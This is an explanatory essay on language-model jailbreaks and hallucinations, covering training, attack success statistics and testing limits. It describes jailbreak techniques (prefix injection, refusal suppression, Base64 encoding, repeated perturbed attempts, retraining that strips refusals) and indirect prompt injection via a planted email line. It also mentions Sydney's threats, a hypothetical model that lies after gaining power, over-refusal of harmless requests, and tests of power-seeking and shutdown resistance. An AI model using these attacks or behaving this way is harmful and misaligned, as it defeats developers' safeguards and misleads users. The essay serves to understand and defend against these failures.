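# Why language models can be jailbroken, and why their false statements are hard to explain and detect

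## How language models write and refuse, and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which words are likely to come next in a passage, adds one of them, and repeats the process until it has written an answer, an essay or a piece of software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and to answer factual questions correctly. Neither kind of training always works. Some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. Models also sometimes give fluent, confident answers to ordinary questions that turn out to be false, and these answers are called hallucinations. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues attribute both problems to the fact that these models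 work with probabilities at every step.

### From a prompt to a sentence

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, while other languages are split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The user's text is the prompt. The software usually places a system prompt before it, containing instructions from the developer that the user does not see. The model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens.

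Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through the layers of a neural network. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers using the network's weights, which are billions of values fixed by training. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with each prompt. The last layer produces a probability for each token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, while "of" and "wasn't" have much lower probabilities.

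The software then picks one token. It could always take the most probable one, but Russinovich and colleagues note that applications rarely do this. Instead, they sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" would come up about 44 times in a hundred. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" from the original prompt is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of its response.

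The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Early tokens also influence everything after them, because the model conditions on its own output just as it does on the user's text. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model that begins its reply to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and then gives an elaborate explanation of why it isn't.

### What training optimises

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjusts the weights to give the token that came next a higher probability. Pretraining minimises the average penalty, which at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "all", the penalty is about 0.8 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of 0.44, and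 about 3.2 if the model gave it 0.04.

A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model that puts a high probability on "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" gets a smaller penalty than one that doesn't. But the penalty formula has no term for truth, so a sentence from a conspiracy site counts the same as one from an encyclopedia. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute confident falsehoods partly to this stage of training and partly to tests that reward guessing, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

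A pretrained model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since lists of exercises contain similar requests one after another.

The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model to predict the next token, using instructions paired with good responses, but calculates the penalty only on the response tokens. In preference training, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. A further stage rewards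 responses that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

Models learn to refuse in the same way. In one instruction-tuning example from the textbook, a user asks how to get someone's social security number, and the assistant apologizes and says that this is illegal. In a preference example, a parent who wants to go to the cinema asks the assistant to chat with a daughter at home and pretend to be the parent. In the chosen response, the assistant declines and suggests a babysitter; in the rejected one, it cheerfully asks for the girl's name. Training on many such examples makes the words of a refusal probable after similar requests. A refusal is therefore text that the model writes token by token, with some probability, like any other text. The trained network contains no line of code that checks the topic and halts.

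Developers also write rules down. Some write a "constitution" of principles, and most use a system prompt. Developers use a constitution to help generate training data or include it in the prompt, and either way it shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs. A filter, which is a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs, comes closer to a hard stop, but it also makes mistakes.

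Preference training doesn't directly reward truth either. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred answer is that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the US. It was chosen because the alternative was just "Yes".

### Jailbreaks, injected instructions and retraining

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, either by training the model or by putting filters around it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term by the attacker's aim, as a prompt from the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates the attempt from the result. The attacker transforms a harmful request *P*, which the model would normally refuse, into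 a new prompt *T*(*P*), and the model produces a response *R*. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, finds that *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge looks at the original request because the rewording may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

The word "normally" matters in that definition. If a model answers a plainly worded forbidden request, its refusal training has failed without any jailbreak. And because the software samples its output, a model may refuse the same request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, so "would refuse" describes how often the model refuses.

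Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. In the form most relevant here, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read while doing a job for somebody else, such as a web page, document or email. Russinovich and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of an email about a quarterly meeting. The email also contains a line telling the model to reply with something else, and some models follow it. The attack is possible because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of tokens. The planted instructions don't have to request anything forbidden. They may ask the model to forward a file, which is harmless when the user wants it forwarded.

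The terminology took time to settle. In his blog post *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison criticized an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for classifying jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks in the broader category of direct prompting attacks, but still uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where users type instructions that compete with the developer's.

A jailbreak changes only the text given to a model and leaves its weights unchanged. Further training that removes a model's refusals or other safeguards, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention, changes the weights. An attacker can do this when the developer publishes the weights or offers customers a retraining service. The change is permanent, and the altered model may comply with plain requests from anyone.

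### False answers and their neighbours

A false answer is an output that states something contrary to fact. It is usually called a "hallucination", and also a "counterfactual output". Here "counterfactual" means contrary to fact, whereas philosophers and statisticians use the word for what would have happened under different conditions.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, split a model's output into separate claims and choose a reference that makes each claim true, false or unknown. They call the output a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and that his novels explore alienation. The claim about the novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

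Whether an output counts as an error then depends on the reference it is checked against. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model is asked where Holmes lives. If it replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is wrong according to the passage but true of the world. A summary that departs from its source is therefore a different kind of error from a false answer, though one sentence can be both. Liu and colleagues also imagine a news report that a company missed analysts' expectations, and a summary that says it exceeded them. The summary is unfaithful whatever the company really earned, and it is also false if the report was accurate.

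An outdated answer was true when the training text was written. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2023 may name the previous holder of an office that changed hands in 2024. The answer is now false, but the cause is clear and newer data fixes it, so there is a good reason to count such errors separately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) does this with a separate set of test questions for outdated knowledge.

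A person lies by asserting what they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it, so a misinformed liar can tell the truth by accident. Calling a model's false answer a lie would require evidence that the network somewhere represents the right answer and that something in its training or instructions favours misleading the reader. The text of the answer can't provide that evidence. Jurafsky and Martin list "deceive" among the words that writers borrow from human psychology, and they ask readers to treat such words as shorthand. Liu and colleagues would like to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's picture of the world and exclude bluffing by a model trained to sound sure. Their formal definition can't make this distinction because it covers only the claims in the output.

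A model can also abstain, by writing "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer a factual question. An abstention asserts nothing, so it isn't a false answer. A wrong answer given with signs of doubt falls between an abstention and a false answer stated as fact. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, counts both "I don't know" and hedged wrong answers as errors, but it counts wrong answers as hallucinations only when the model presents them as fact. A wrong answer with a phrase like "many people believe" still counts as a hallucination.

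### Two meanings of "confident"

An answer can sound confident, because it says "definitely" or doesn't hedge, or it can be confident in the sense that the model gave it a high probability. The two often differ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that the company's researchers asked a popular chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai and got three different dates, all wrong. They also got three wrong titles for his dissertation, each stated confidently. If the model had put 95% of its probability on a single date, three independent draws would have produced three different dates less than 1% of the time. Most likely the model spread its probability thinly over many dates, which a reader couldn't tell from the wording of a flat answer.

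The internal sense also needs care, because the network assigns probabilities to tokens and one fact can be worded in many ways. "7 March" and "March 7th" split the probability of the same date, so a model can give each phrase a modest probability even when the date's total probability is high.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and overconfident if it rains on only half of them. A single dry day isn't enough to judge the forecaster. To check a model, a tester collects the answers it gave with 90% confidence, whether stated or computed, and sees whether nine in ten are correct. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of those answers will be false. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. In a town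 where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A model may respond to a jailbreak by writing out forbidden instructions that are wrong and would never do what the attacker wants. This is a jailbreak, because the model has done what its developer trained it not to do, and it is also a false answer. It counts as a *success* under the definition in *SoK* if the judge takes "fulfils the intent" to mean compliance, but not if the judge requires the instructions to work. Published success rates can differ solely because judges read this phrase differently.

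Suppose the chatbot had guessed a fourth date for Kalai's birthday and got it right. The answer would be true, and a test that scores only correctness would give it full marks, though the model had no better grounds for it than for the other three. Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to include true statements that lack grounds. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) include content that lacks support in the source, even though it may be accurate. Their example is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds, without support from the reference text, that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim "unknown" if the reference doesn't settle it, which is not enough to count as a hallucination. The narrower definition is easier to apply for a reader who wants to know whether to believe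 a particular sentence, but it doesn't address whether the model would get the next such question right.

Last, a model may refuse a harmless request, such as a novelist's question about how detectives recognise a forged signature. This is the opposite error from a jailbreak, and the two trade off, since a developer who makes refusals more likely across the board will usually get more refusals of harmless requests. A refusal differs from an abstention because the model declines over what the user asked, not because it lacks an answer, though "I can't help with that" could express either. The refusal alone is not a false answer, but it contains one if the model adds that the law forbids any discussion of forgery.

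## What "unpredictable" and "uncontrollable" mean for a language model

Critics often call language models unpredictable and uncontrollable. Each word covers several claims, some much better supported by evidence than others. A developer can nearly eliminate one kind of unpredictability by changing a setting, but another kind may remain no matter how much they test the model.

### Four senses of "unpredictable"

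A language model is unpredictable in the most familiar sense because the software draws each token at random, so nobody can say which answer the next run will give. The probabilities behind the draw are much steadier, and a developer can compute them. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes nearly all of the variation. A little remains because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs and round them differently, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models each of 159 forbidden requests 500 times at temperature zero, and the share of requests that succeeded at least once barely rose with the extra attempts.

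A model can also answer one prompt consistently but answer differently when the wording changes slightly. At a temperature of one, Hughes and colleagues compared sending a request 500 times in identical text with sending 500 superficially altered versions that a person would read as the same request. At least one altered version jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, for 68% of the requests, which was 3.5 times the rate for identical text. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was 56%, or 22 times the rate for identical text. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this sensitivity to wording, because the network computes different probabilities for each version.

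Some behaviour is unpredictable only because it is rare. If a model does something once in a million prompts, a tester who tries a thousand will probably never see it.

The last sense concerns training. Developers choose the examples and the penalty, but not the rule the network ends up following on prompts unlike those examples. The surprise is sometimes welcome, as when a model trained to follow instructions mostly in English also follows them in other languages. An unwelcome example is Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot, which threatened to kill an Australian philosophy professor, as the philosopher Marcus Arvan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water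 and weed without knowing how the plant works.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that the upper bound after *n* tests with no failures is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

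That bound still allows many failures when a model is widely used. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures. The real number could be zero, but the test can't distinguish the two cases. Lowering the bound to one expected failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

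The calculation also assumes that the developer drew the test prompts independently from the same mix that users will send. Attackers break this assumption because they look for prompts that make the model fail.

### Two senses of "uncontrollable"

Developers can steer what a language model usually does, so models are not "uncontrollable" in that sense. When Hughes and colleagues put their 159 forbidden requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once each in plain words, only one (0.6%) succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on forbidden prompts with random disturbances added. The pretrained model gave an unsafe response about half the time, according to an automatic judge that also flags plenty of harmless text. After post-training, the rate for a typical prompt was near 1%, according to Biroli's fitted figures.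 The comparison is rough because Biroli set the strength of the disturbance to suit each model, but the drop is large.

The claim worth arguing about is that no developer can guarantee a model's behaviour in the worst case. One Claude model complied with one request in 159, but it eventually complied with 78% of them when Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 altered attempts at each. A company deciding whether to use the model for customer service would care mostly about the first figure, while one worried about a determined attacker would care about the second.

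### How the odds grow with repeated attempts

If a prompt draws out a forbidden answer with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

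The attack success rate (ASR) grows more slowly when averaged over many prompts. Hughes and colleagues found that after *N* attempts it roughly follows a power law, −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000. A curve through those two points has *b* ≈ 0.28 and would reach only about 88% at 100,000 attempts. They also fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the ASR at 10,000. For text prompts, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, though they were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

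According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the exponentials average out to a power law because of the hardest prompts. Imagine three prompts that succeed on average once in 10, once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 attempts. After 100 attempts, the easiest has almost certainly succeeded and the other two probably haven't, so the average chance of at least one success is about 37%. After 10,000 attempts, the middle one has almost certainly succeeded too, and the average is about 70%. Each prompt's chance rises quickly, but the rises come at very different numbers of attempts, so the average climbs in steps. With hundreds of prompts, the steps blur into a smooth, slow curve.

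Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the density of prompts with single-attempt success probability *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. When *b* is below 1, prompts are therefore concentrated at very low probabilities. The result also explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an attack success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every prompt jailbroke the model within the permitted attempts, so there was no such concentration of very hard prompts.

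Biroli disputes that the exponent is fixed. His "trap model", borrowed from the physics of glass, gives each attempt a success probability of e^(−α − η/*T*), capped at 1. Here α is the prompt's baseline resistance, η is an extra random barrier that changes with each variation of the prompt, and *T* is the temperature. Across prompts, the combined resistance roughly follows a bell curve. This makes extremely hard prompts scarcer than a power law requires, so the exponent should keep rising with more attempts. Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, running up to 10,000 attempts per prompt on two of them. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

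Earlier work reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth in success. Biroli attributes this change to the size of the test set. With only 400 prompts, all but the hardest have almost certainly succeeded after enough attempts, and the average then follows that one prompt's exponential curve. Adding prompts delays the change. A stricter judge also delays it, because fewer responses count as successes. For one model, the change came at around 100 attempts under a lenient judge and, according to the fitted law, would come near 20,000 under a strict one.

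The disagreement matters for long forecasts. Biroli fitted his formula to 100 variations of each prompt, sampling 300 responses to each variation. The formula then predicted, to within a factor of about 1.2, the share of prompts for which every attempt would still have failed after as many as 10,000 variations, with one response to each. Power laws fitted to the same range of up to 100 variations were off by factors of 1.4 to 20. Biroli didn't test the large commercial models that Hughes and colleagues attacked, so a fixed exponent may still work for extrapolating tenfold on those models, but it seems unreliable for extrapolating a hundredfold.

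Both formulas give every prompt some chance of success, so both imply that any prompt will eventually succeed if it is tried enough times. The data can't confirm this. Under stricter judging, as many as 43 of Biroli's 400 prompts never succeeded, and 10,000 failures are consistent with either a one-in-a-billion chance or no chance at all. Wolf, Wies and colleagues approach the question by proof in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, discussed in "Whether jailbreaks can be ruled out in principle".

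Unpredictability can also hinder attackers. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky) considers people who can influence a model only through examples in the prompt. It shows that the number of mistakes the model will make on restricted requests can be provably impossible to approximate, so an attacker may not be able to break its safeguards predictably. This protection is limited, because an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need to know which attempt will work.

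### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If a test records only pass or fail, two prompts that both produce a refusal look the same, even if one had a 1% chance of producing something forbidden and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues measure this chance directly and call it the elicitation probability.

Their method resembles the way engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. They compute the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, keep the ten highest, and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

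To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 test queries were used to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

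Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

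The method also applies to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for various jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does on a real task.

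Low probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk in their data could be high even though no single query was likely to produce a forbidden answer.

The forecasts never extended more than a thousandfold beyond the test set, but going from a thousand tests to a billion queries is a millionfold increase. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. The method therefore helps predict rare behavior, but it offers little protection against an attacker who adapts or a situation unlike any in the tests.

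### Arvan's argument that testing cannot establish alignment

Arvan is mainly concerned with situations unlike any in the tests. He argues that people can place a model in endlessly many situations, so its training could have produced any of endlessly many functions (complete rules linking inputs to outputs). Researchers can observe the model in only some of those situations. For example, they can simulate giving it control of critical infrastructure, but they can't safely give it real control. Whatever they observe will fit both a well-behaved function and others that match it so far but differ from it later.

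Arvan's example compares "tell humans the truth" with a function under which the model tells the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lies from then on. No test before that moment could distinguish the two. That date has passed, but any later one would work as well. He concludes that testing can never reliably establish alignment, meaning behaviour in line with human values. He also makes the stronger claim that misalignment is always more probable, because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones.

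A model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and Arvan exaggerates in calling it uncountable. Arvan's argument only requires that there be too many prompts to test, which is still true.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would rule out all learning from experience. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, uses gravity as an example. Everything observed so far is equally consistent with gravity stopping next year or the year after, but people reject those theories because a permanent law is simpler. The best reply, also in the discussion, is that simplicity may be a safe guide to nature but not to a trained model, since training can have complicated, unintended effects that appear only when conditions change. This reply has some merit. Nothing suggests that gravity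 depends on the date, whereas a model reads text full of dates, and Arvan points out that models can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. But an argument that relies on this reply is no longer a proof, because it depends on how often training produces functions of this kind, which is an empirical question.

Evidence can also favour a hypothesis without proving it. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests. If it misbehaved on 1% of such prompts, it would have had only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all, so the testers can nearly rule that out. Arvan is right that they can't use this result to distinguish a model that always behaves from one that will change later, because both would pass. But the stronger claim doesn't follow, because the number of alternatives doesn't determine their probability. Someone could assign a 0.5% chance to the model changing in the first year,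 0.25% to the second, 0.125% to the third and so on forever, and the total would be 1%. Whether 1% is too low depends on what is known about training, not on how many functions are possible.

Testers can also simulate a future date instead of waiting for it, because a model with fixed weights has no internal clock and gets the date from its input. Arvan would reply that a model may detect that the date is false.

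Engineers have tools besides testing. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion cites Intel, which paid $475 million to recall a processor with a faulty division circuit in 1994. Nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, which checks a design mathematically. According to the commenter, Intel has since avoided another major recall over a design error. But a language model lacks a division circuit's exact specification and parts designed for known purposes, and the commenter doesn't claim that formal verification would work on one.

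Developers can still inspect all of a model's weights, and if a model with fixed weights is going to lie after a certain date, those weights must already contain whatever will make it do so. In a modest example of what inspection can add, Biroli trained a probe on a model's activations at the end of each altered prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe accounted for 69% of the variation in how well different alterations of the same prompt worked. Arvan objects that researchers must also interpret what they find inside a network, and that their interpretations rest on the same limited range of situations.

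Specialists disagree about how much can be learned by inspecting a network's internals. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of trying to reverse-engineer networks have yielded little insight into their behaviour. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to such sceptics that successes are increasing fast. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends combining inspection with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts. This seems the most sensible course, since researchers can use interpretations to help choose which situations to test, then use the results to catch wrong interpretations.

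Arvan's remedy is to treat models as societies treat people, using police, military and social practices to deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. But relying on deterrence means expecting it to keep working because it has worked before. If a finite record can't show that a model will keep telling the truth, it can't show that the model will keep responding to punishment either.

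## Why training a model to refuse does not remove what it refuses

Pretraining teaches a model to write about almost anything people discuss on the web, including fraud and weapons. Later, refusal training makes "I can't help with that" the probable reply to some requests, but it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak is possible whenever rephrasing the request makes a refusal improbable again.

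### Competing objectives

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why jailbreak prompts exist. One, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to do several things that can conflict: continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

An example is prefix injection, in which the attacker tells the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal would then be a strange continuation, because people rarely agree to something and decline it in the next sentence. In refusal suppression, another attack of this kind, the attacker tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal.

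Wei and colleagues tried both attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4, using 32 forbidden requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered one request when asked plainly, seven with prefix injection, and eight with refusal suppression. It answered only two when the required prefix was a neutral greeting, and none when the refusal suppression instructions were reversed. The numbers are small, but these controls suggest that the attacks worked because of what the added text asked for, not just because text was added.

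### Mismatched generalisation

The other proposed cause is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. During pretraining on web text, a model learns languages, codes and file formats that may never appear in its refusal examples. The model can read and answer requests in these forms, but its training never made it likely to refuse them. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

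Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 12. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered three and Claude answered none. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, mostly because it couldn't read Base64. The more capable models were therefore easier to attack this way. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fix the problem by itself, and argued that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

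The most successful attack combined several techniques and worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Each of the two stronger models answered every request under at least one of 28 attacks. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 new requests, and at least one succeeded for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. They counted any reply that addressed the request as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

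Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or weights of these models, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these causes a "prominent hypothesis".

Later experiments mostly concern mismatched generalisation, and much of the evidence supports it. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* tested language games such as Pig Latin, which rewrite sentences according to a rule, and found that refusal training is highly specific to the format of its examples. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared five families of attack on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation, which disguises the wording of a request, had the highest overall success rate and worked at least occasionally on every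 model. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, which fits the claim that size alone doesn't solve the problem, though the range of sizes was narrow.

### Refusals that go only a few tokens deep

Prefix injection works because the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced this to how refusal training changes a model. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The post-trained Llama began over 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

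The researchers then gave both versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token *v*. The divergence is zero when the versions agree exactly. It was much higher over the first few tokens of an answer than later. After those first tokens, the post-trained model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the pretrained model did.

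A further experiment showed that starting a model's reply with a refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even without refusal training. The pretrained Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, even if the second stays close to one. The training data rarely corrects this, because people who write example refusals don't start to comply and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies that the model produces. Once nearly all of these open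 with a refusal, training has little chance to penalise what would have followed a different opening.

The proposed repair was to train on exactly those unnatural cases. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. Otherwise they inserted the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to break off and refuse. They mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would stay useful. The success rates of several attacks on the post-trained Llama fell considerably:

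| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised suffix added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling settings varied | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair reduced answer quality only slightly. Judges preferred the repaired model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the repair. But optimised suffixes still worked on nearly one request in five, and the model remained vulnerable to retraining on harmful examples.

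A little retraining can undo shallow refusals. Qi and colleagues retrained the original post-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, and after only six updates to its weights the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. In a separate experiment, they added a penalty for changing these predictions, and the rate after full retraining was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A company that sells retraining as a service could apply this penalty whenever customers retrain a model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

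Later work has extended refusal training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard form of preference training on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them again partway through a reply. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply got longer. A shallowly trained model can therefore keep writing a harmful answer even when its activations strongly indicate that the answer is harmful.

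### Jailbreaks as optimisation against a finished model

Shallow training explains why certain attacks are easy, but attackers could still search for others if the training were deeper. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes this search with the same mathematics that developers use for preference training.

In its idealised form, preference training produces the model with the highest average reward *R* minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model's text fluent. The trained model's probability for each reply is the original probability multiplied by *e*^(*R*/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If a harmful reply's reward is 10β lower than a refusal's, training makes it about 22,000 times less probable relative to the refusal. But a reply that had some probability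 before training still has some afterwards. Wei and colleagues had already cited this kind of penalty as a reason competing objectives would persist in larger models.

Beetham and colleagues write the attacker's problem in the same form. The attacker looks for additions to a prompt that score highly on an "unsafe" reward minus a penalty for straying from natural text. The reward rises as a compliant reply becomes more probable. If an attacker could apply the exact opposite of the safety reward directly to the model's replies, the two exponential factors would cancel and the pretrained model's probabilities would return. A prompt gives the attacker much less precise control, and how far it can undo the safety training is partly an empirical question. The attacker has the advantage of moving last, since the developer has to fix the weights before release and the attacker can then search against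 them for as long as the service allows.

The search can be simple. Beetham and colleagues proved that an attacker who draws *N* candidates at random and keeps the best one falls short of an ideal attacker by at most a constant divided by *N* − 1, in a measure that includes the penalty. Doubling the number of candidates roughly halves this bound. They caution that the guarantee may not hold in realistic conditions, partly because it depends on a reliable judge of which replies are harmful.

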